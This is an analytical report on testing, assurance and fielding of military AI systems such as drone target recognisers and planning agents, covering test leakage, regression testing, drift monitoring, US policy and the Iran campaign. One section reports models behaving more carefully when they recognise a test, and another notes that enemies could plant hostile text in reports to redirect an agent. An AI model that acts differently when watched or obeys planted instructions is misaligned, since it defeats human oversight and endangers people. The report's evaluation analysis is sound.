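A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Suppose a planning agent can solve 70% of new problems, but 30% of the test problems have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. It will score 79%. Military planning tests could leak if they reuse problems from published manuals or old exercises.

The simplest remedy for test questions leaking into training data is to use fresh ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from flaws of the previous three months. Private questions also help, and comparing scores on private and public questions can reveal a leak. When Artificial Analysis introduced its current question set in October 2026, the average scores of 86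 models on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points. That suggests publication hadn't inflated the scores much by then, but models trained later could still learn the public questions.

Writing new questions takes time, so testers increasingly have models do it. A language-model agent wrote all 6,000 questions in the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test from academic and industry sources. This works best when the source determines the answer. It is riskier for planning problems, because a model that overlooks cloud cover when choosing weapons may also overlook it when writing the problems. Officers should add cases from real operations and check a sample of the model's answers.

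### When a model recognises a test

Test scenarios often differ from real work. The place names are invented, the reports are unusually tidy, and a crisis begins within minutes. Developers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, the results will overstate how carefully it behaves in service.

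This doesn't require an intention to deceive. Training may have rewarded caution in situations that resemble tests. Behaviour can also depend closely on context, as Nief and colleagues found when they changed a model's standing instruction.

More trials of the same kind won't reveal that an agent behaves differently in service than in tests. Suppose the agent asks permission before every restricted action in tests but fails to ask 3% of the time in service. It would complete 1,000 test trials without a failure, and the tiny margin of error calculated from them would not apply to its failure rate in service.

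Testers can make scenarios from records of real missions and, in a copy of the system that can't send orders, mix some into ordinary work without notice. They can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. A difference in behaviour is a warning, but finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the model may have detected that both versions were tests. Blocking the most dangerous actions with a separate program is safer than relying on the model to avoid them.

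### What a change can invalidate

An acceptance test, however good, applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Commercial language models change every few months, and in 2026 the Pentagon replaced the models inside systems it was already using. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September, including all the work on Maven. The move followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

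Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found another model, Grok, far faster. These reactions are useful, but they aren't evidence that the new models make fewer targeting errors. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for an earlier OpenAI model. An operator who had learned how far to trust the earlier model would have had to relearn how far to trust the new one.

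Smaller changes can matter as much.

| Change | Old results that may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost all of them | Complete tasks, and how operators use the system |
| New sensor | Recall, false alarms and confidence | Fresh images from that sensor |
| Changed prompt | Any behaviour that depends on instructions | The exact prompt used in service |
| New tool or data source | Limits on what the agent can do or read | New actions, and hostile text in the new source |
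| Stored memory | Results from an agent with an empty memory | The same tasks with and without the memory |

A language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, so an enemy could plant hostile text for the agent to read, such as a report containing an order to ignore a certain airfield.

Changes to an agent's memory are the easiest to miss. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent tracks ships and passes its picture of them from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses beside real observations, so the next officer can't tell which is which. Nobody has installed new software, so the usual rules don't require a new test. Wiping the memory would return the agent to the state that was tested, but it would also erase the picture the agent is there to pass on.

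### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test runs old test cases on a new version to check whether anything that used to work now fails. Suppose the accepted agent solves 180 of 200 planning problems and the new version solves 184. The total has improved, but the new version may have solved 16 additional problems and failed 12 that the accepted agent solved, and those 12 could all involve refuelling.

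Random variation makes the comparison harder. If every problem has a 90% chance of success on each run, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 36 of the 200 problems, more than the 28 changes in this example. Testers should first run the old version twice. If those two runs agree on 198 problems, the 12 losses probably reflect a real change.

Testers need many tasks to detect a small decline in performance. If they give each version its own set of tasks, they need nearly 700 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number. The Pentagon aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for either kind of test unless the tasks and graders are ready beforehand.

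A staged release limits the harm from faults the tests miss. The new version can first run beside the accepted one without anyone acting on its plans. One unit then uses it, and others follow if the results are good. If a serious fault occurs in one task in 200, a unit that performs 300 tasks has a 78% chance of encountering it at least once. If 50 such units switched together, they would encounter it about 75 times. The trial unit should work in varied conditions, because a unit that spends a quiet month at a training base may miss many of the faults that would appear in combat.

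### Drift monitoring

A system's performance can also drift without an update, as the enemy adapts or an agent's memory grows. Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, such as the brightness of a drone's images. For agents, monitors also need to record actions, including which tools the agent uses and how often it repeats a step.

An unusual reading can come from a fault in the system or a real change in the situation. If a drone raises half as many alerts as last month, its recogniser may have deteriorated, or the vehicles it was detecting may have left. If a planning agent changes its priorities, it may have misinterpreted the commander's instructions or processed a new intelligence report. To tell which, someone has to check a random sample of outputs against the best available evidence.

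The monitor also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose it compares each week's error rate with the previous week's and raises an alarm if the rate has risen by at least one percentage point. If the error rate rises by 0.2 points a week, the alarm never sounds, but after a year the rate is more than 10 points higher.

One solution that Richard and colleagues describe is to freeze a copy of the accepted system, including its original memory, and give it a sample of the live inputs that the deployed system receives. If the two begin to disagree, the deployed system's accumulated memory may be the cause. But both will fail if the enemy adopts camouflage that neither can recognise, so comparing them doesn't replace checks against ground truth.

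### Returning to an earlier version

When a new version fails, the army will want to restore the old one. For the drone's recogniser, it may only need to reload one file, provided it kept that file and the camera is the same. For an agent, the army also needs the old prompt, tools and memory. Restoring last month's memory removes the bad entries added since then, but also everything useful the agent has learned in that time.

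A correction must also reach every copy. If one agent wrongly records that a bridge is intact and two others use this in their plans, deleting the original record doesn't change the plans. Richard and colleagues describe proposed methods that trace such dependencies. In command and control, however, the damage may occur before the correction arrives, and restoring an earlier version cannot undo an air strike.

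The old version may not be available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and the dispute with Anthropic shows that the buyer may also forbid the model's use. An army that depends on a commercial model should therefore keep a second accepted system ready, even if it performs slightly worse.

### Expiry dates for evidence

Ordinary approvals usually last until someone declares a change. For systems that change by themselves, Richard and colleagues suggest setting a condition under which evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They cite medical devices, for which US regulators can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. An army could likewise allow routine map updates without a new acceptance test but require one for a new model.

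The approval for the planning agent might expire after six months, when its memory exceeds the largest size tested, or when fewer than 85 of 100 plans in a monthly audit are sound. The audit threshold is difficult to choose. An agent whose true success rate is still 90% would fail about 4% of audits by chance, and would have a 39% chance of failing at least one in a year. An agent whose success rate had fallen to 80% would still pass about 13% of audits.

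A stricter threshold causes more needless retests, and a looser one leaves a bad agent in service longer. Larger audits reduce both problems but take more of officers' time. Richard and colleagues list how much change should trigger retesting or withdrawal among the main unsolved questions. Until there is better evidence, each army has to choose its own threshold, and it should do so before the first disappointing audit, because the pressure to keep the system running will be greatest at that point.

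## What evidence would justify fielding

The army now has the drone's scores on real images, a corrected estimate from simulated missions, a calibration table and the results of crew trials. An official still has to decide whether this evidence justifies putting the drone into service for a particular job. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured set of claims, the evidence for each claim, and the argument that connects them.

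### An assurance case for the recogniser

The case begins with one claim narrow enough to test: trained crews can rely on version 4 of the recogniser to decide where to look next over temperate farmland in daylight. It does not cover snow, version 5 or any decision to fire. The team writing the case then keeps splitting the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect.

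| Claim | Main evidence | Can simulation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser finds at least 90% of air-defence vehicles, and 80% against each background | Independent test set of real images, run on the drone's processor | Partly, if live missions correct the simulator's error |
| It raises false alarms on at most 0.9% of other vehicles | Real flights over ordinary traffic | Little need, since lorries and tractors are easy to film |
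| No common condition inside the envelope defeats it | A search for failures in simulated scenes | Mostly, with live checks of the failures found |
| Its stated confidence matches its record | Real calibration images from each part of the envelope | Only as a supplement |
| Alerts reach the operator in time | Flights with the real radio and processor | Partly, for jamming and crowded networks |
| Crews reject false alerts and keep searching for missed vehicles | Trials with typical soldiers | The pictures can be simulated, but not the soldiers |

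Simulation works best where well-understood physics determines the answer, or where testers only want to find faults they can then confirm in flight. Live evidence is essential where a claim depends on people, the enemy's choices, or image details that a network may pick up but a person would not. The case for fielding also needs claims about the data, for example that no test image was used to train the network or tune the simulator.

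Any claim based on evidence also depends on an assumption. Suppose the recogniser found 98 of the 103 vehicles in the test set, which is enough to pass. To conclude that it will find 90% of the vehicles in a border district, the army must assume that those vehicles are like the ones in the test set. The assurance case states this assumption in writing so that a critic can challenge it. The critic might point out that all 103 vehicles came from two exercises and had the same netting. The team would then have to collect more evidence or narrow the claim.

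Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer judges each of the six claims in the table to be 95% likely, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 70%.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, a type of assurance case, was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. An army can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue that the drone should not enter service.

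### Three uses of the same recogniser

How much evidence the army needs depends on what happens after an alert. A recogniser might find 90% of air-defence vehicles and raise false alarms on 0.9% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 air-defence vehicles and 1,000 others, it would raise nine correct alerts and nine false ones.

If an analyst uses the alerts only to decide where to look, checking the nine mistakes takes her a few minutes. The army mainly needs to know that this doesn't crowd out other work, and that she still looks for the vehicle the recogniser missed.

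Suppose the army arms the drone and has an officer approve or reject each target. If officers catch 90% of the wrong alerts and approve all the right ones, about 9% of strikes will hit the wrong vehicle. To reduce that to 1%, they must catch 99% of the wrong alerts. Demonstrating that rate under the zero-failure rule requires them to catch 299 wrong alerts in a row. The test should use the recogniser's own mistakes rather than planted pictures, because a tractor that looks like a launcher is harder to reject than a bus.

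With no officer approving targets, half the strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to run the recogniser on about 33,000 non-target vehicles without a false alarm. The 1% is only an illustration, since the law of armed conflict sets no such percentage.

| | Cue an analyst | Propose a target for approval | Engage without approval |
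|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a false alarm | A wasted look | A wrong strike if the officer also errs | A wrong strike |
| Most important measurement | Recall and workload | Share of wrong targets officers catch at wartime speed | Rate of wrong strikes by the whole system |
| Main use of simulation | Filling in rare conditions | Supplying scenes for officers to judge | Finding failures before live trials |
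| Trials of enemy deception | Useful | Essential | Essential, and repeated as the enemy adapts |

Human approval reduces the evidence needed about the machine only if the army has evidence that the people approving its outputs reject bad ones. An officer who approves everything adds no check, so the system then needs the evidence in the last column.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, makes a similar distinction. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

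President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer and urged the department to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse the categories. It isn't clear whether the department met the deadline, so the rules described here come from the 2023 text.

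The unarmed drone falls outside the directive. An armed version that needed an officer's approval for each target would be semi-autonomous, so it would need realistic testing and a legal review, but not the special review by senior officials. An operator could easily make it autonomous, however. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so an operator who told the drone to attack any air-defence vehicle of a certain type in a valley would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

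Three senior officials would have to approve the drone before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before fielding. At the second review, they check that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment and the data, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change in the algorithm, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

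The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop".

It also sets no error rate. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". This flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew under missile attack may accept risks that nobody would accept from a weapon used over a village. But each programme then has to choose its own figure.

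These rules may not cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. A bad recommendation from such software can still lead to a strike on the wrong building.

### Legal weapons reviews

Lawyers also have to review a new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

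The evidence should show, among other things, that soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Lawyers can assess this for a shell from drawings and firing tables, but for a learned component they need test results, and an overall false-alarm rate isn't enough. Suppose the recogniser mistakes 20% of grain lorries for launchers, and grain lorries make up 2% of traffic. These errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so the recogniser could still meet the 0.9% limit, yet endanger farmers across the district at harvest time. The test report should therefore list errors by type of civilian vehicle.

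A favourable review covers the weapon for its intended uses, but it doesn't make each attack lawful. A commander must still judge whether a particular vehicle is a military target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Frequent updates make legal review harder. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) takes it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. If engineers retrain a recogniser every week, lawyers can't repeat the full review each time. They could define in the first review which changes it covers, and ask for new test results whenever an update goes beyond those changes.

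### Whether delay costs lives

The argument for fielding a system early assumes that the system would save lives, that testing delays its use, and that a month of combat provides more information than a month of trials.

The first premise assumes part of what the tests are meant to find out. Suppose a working system would save 10 lives a month, a faulty one would cause 30 deaths a month, and the remaining tests, which would reveal any fault, take three months. If the system works, fielding it now would save 30 lives during those months. If it is faulty, fielding it now would cause 90 deaths. Fielding now therefore saves lives on average only if the chance that the system works is above 75%. If soldiers would notice the fault and withdraw the system after a month, it would cause 30 deaths instead of 90, and the required chance would fall to 50%. The case for fielding early therefore depends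 heavily on how quickly anyone would notice a failure.

The second premise is only partly true. In December 2025 GAO noted that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and that programmes often blamed delays on problems found in testing. According to GAO, the tests mostly exposed plans that had been unrealistic from the start. But it found that test policies for the largest programmes mostly lacked practices that could save time without cutting tests, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short cycles.

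A case from the 1991 Gulf War supports the third premise and shows its limit. Combat use revealed a fault in the Patriot air-defence system that testing had missed. The system's clock drifted further the longer it ran. Israeli crews noticed the effect in the field and engineers wrote a correction, but it reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia one day after an Iraqi missile had killed 28 American soldiers there.

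A recogniser's failures are harder to notice. Nobody sees the launcher it missed, and after a strike it may be impossible to tell what a burnt vehicle was. The best reply to the argument is to field the drone early for surveillance, have people check a random sample of its output, and keep it from proposing strikes until those checks justify it. The army would then gain field experience with much less risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. This reply is weaker for a missile interceptor, which is useful only if it fires, and an army already under missile attack may reasonably accept weaker evidence.

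### Whether beating the old method is enough

People make mistakes, so demanding perfection from a machine seems unreasonable. In the Air Force's third planning trial, people working under pressure produced valid plans only 48% of the time. If a new system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, refusing to field it would keep the worse method in use.

The argument depends on a fair comparison, in which crews and software judge the same images under the same time limits, with access to their usual information. Maven scored 60% against the analysts' 84% in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, so it would have failed this test on accuracy, though it might still have been useful for finding places to look.

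A system can also have a lower error rate than human analysts and still make more errors, because it proposes more targets. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a day and 5% are wrong, an average of 2.5 mistakes. Software that proposes 1,000 a day with 3% wrong makes 30 mistakes, 12 times as many. A recogniser's test score can't show that more strikes may end a war sooner, as supporters could argue, because that claim is about the whole campaign.

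The pattern of errors matters as well. If 100 drones carry the same recogniser, they may all miss the same vehicles, whereas 100 analysts who each miss 10% of vehicles will probably miss different ones. An enemy who discovers such a shared weakness can exploit it against all of the drones.

Comparison with the previous method is still a sensible minimum test, provided it counts the total harm expected at the planned pace of operations. Passing it isn't enough to satisfy the law of armed conflict, which requires feasible precautions in each attack even if the previous method was worse.

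### Systems that nobody can test realistically

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on computing for President Reagan's planned missile shield. In the essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody could ever justifiably trust the shield's software. Large programs always contain serious faults when people first use them in earnest, and this one would face its first realistic test in a nuclear attack. No other method, such as mathematical proof or simulation, could replace that test, and the attack would end before anyone could correct the program.

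Much of the first premise still holds for missile defence, where testers can only simulate a large attack. Whether it holds for the drone depends on how the drone is used. An army can fly surveillance missions over real traffic and its own exercises, and later over a real enemy, without firing anything. Experience, including the timing error in the Patriot's clock, supports the second premise well.

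The third premise is the most open to challenge. The rest of Parnas's panel replied that designers could divide the shield into loosely connected groups of weapons, each able to fight alone, and test the groups separately. But groups tested separately can share a weakness, so a new decoy that works against one interceptor may work against all of them. For the drone, a simple separate program could prevent firing outside a marked area, and engineers could check that program much more thoroughly than a neural network. The program couldn't distinguish a launcher from a grain lorry inside the area, however.

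Parnas's conclusion also depends on what people mean by trust. A government might sensibly keep an untestable shield as a last resort if it would be no worse off when the shield failed. But Reagan's aim was to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas argued that a country that couldn't trust its shield would keep its nuclear weapons. A commander who sends soldiers down a road because the drone reports no launchers there also needs a system he can trust. Parnas's argument is stronger when more plans depend on the system working.

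### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favours speed. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute.

That exception protects the legal requirement for operational tests of major weapon programmes. The department's manuals on testing AI and accrediting simulations aren't statutes, so the board could presumably waive parts of them. The 30 days also leave little time for testing. Detecting a five-point fall in a new agent's success rate takes nearly 700 tasks, so evaluators would have to grade about 23 plans every day. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the department hasn't built enough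 capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its text contains no one-month deployment deadline, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute one to it. They also criticise it for naming no office responsible for assurance. It does give the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write an assurance strategy and submit standard test methods. White House officials will review the methods before any publication, and some methods may remain classified.

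The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Operating conditions are specified because testers can't cover everything, so an acceptance test can't show robustness in this literal sense. A more practical reading is that a system should warn its operator when it leaves those conditions, such as when a drone flies into fog.

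Part of the year's policy grew out of the dispute with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February statement that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them. The department answered that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use the company's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

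The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amodei's claim was about reliability, though his statement gave no test results. The department's claim was about who should decide. Test results could in principle settle only the first. The department's position became policy. GAO reports that the January strategy calls for models free from usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications. NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule also helps keep test results valid, because an unannounced update could make earlier results worthless.

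### Proposed laws

Bills in the U.S. Senate would turn some of these policies into law. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, covers weapons as well as software that recommends targets. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had completed realistic tests and a legal review, documented the known limitations and failure modes, and arranged for logging and monitoring. Contractors supplying frontier models would have to report poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovering it.

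Gillibrand's bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as the defence of bases and crewed vehicles. A drone that hunted air-defence vehicles on its own would fit none of them.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), could permit such a drone after senior review, but the drone could not choose new targets after losing its radio link. The bill would require an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and tests that include realistic civilian activity. Under the bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation. Requiring this would be better, because the value of human approval depends on operators having that time.

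Senator Mark Kelly instead added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on such rules in committee. The testing rules in Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills, like the directive, set no maximum error rate, so officials would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

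### Whether officials can judge the evidence

Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to keep a central record of weapon failures. That office had about two programmes per civilian post before the 2025 cuts and nearly four by early 2026, even though its list of programmes had become much shorter. The ratio is rough because it leaves out military staff and includes some administrative posts.

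GAO found in June 2026 that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to handle classified information. Staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the armed services might use the faster "middle tier" route to avoid some tests. The office was still analysing its workload in June. A November 2025 memorandum from the defense secretary had directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

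In October 2026 GAO reported that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for AI guidance, had similar problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of its forum for resolving responsible-AI issues, and act on its workforce needs. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February.

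GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money.

The United States still has test centres, detailed manuals and experienced evaluators, and can probably examine a few important systems well. There is much less reason to think it can do this for hundreds of uses, or for every new model within a month. An assurance case doesn't solve this lack of capacity, because a long document is of little use if nobody has time to challenge it.

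### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest reported test of AI-assisted targeting in combat. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and a press report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The press report doesn't give the number of proposed targets that people rejected, changed or checked independently.

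Neither figure measures accuracy. A total of 13,000 strikes could include 130 on the wrong target (1%) or 650 (5%). The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and it leaves out every real target the software missed. A high count shows that the system helped people work quickly, or at least didn't stop them.

Maven's 2024 scores don't supply the missing evidence, because they measure how well an earlier version identified objects. In Iran, the system reportedly also used a language model to rank targets. Even if the software identifies every object correctly, a strike can be wrong because the targeted building's use may have changed.

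That appears to have happened in late February, when a missile struck a school in Minab in south-eastern Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises press reports on the investigation. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The US had previously classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, but used a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

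These reports don't establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. The reported causes are an outdated record and a note that never reached the people who needed it, and both problems predated the AI system.

The strike still matters to the case for fielding AI because software that draws on such a database can rank an outdated target with high confidence, and a test of its image recognition would not reveal the problem. An assurance case for targeting software therefore needs a separate claim, with a date and a source, that someone has recently confirmed what each building is used for. Some targeting experts quoted in the press suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps, which could flag a school for a person to check.

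Speed makes that check harder. Thirty minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

To measure accuracy in a campaign, investigators would need to draw a random sample of strikes and establish what was at each site from evidence that the original targeting didn't use, such as ground reports or later imagery from another sensor. If they checked 299 strikes and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%, which would still allow up to 130 wrong strikes among 13,000. They would also need to sample the proposals that officers rejected, to estimate how many of the software's mistakes the officers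 had caught.
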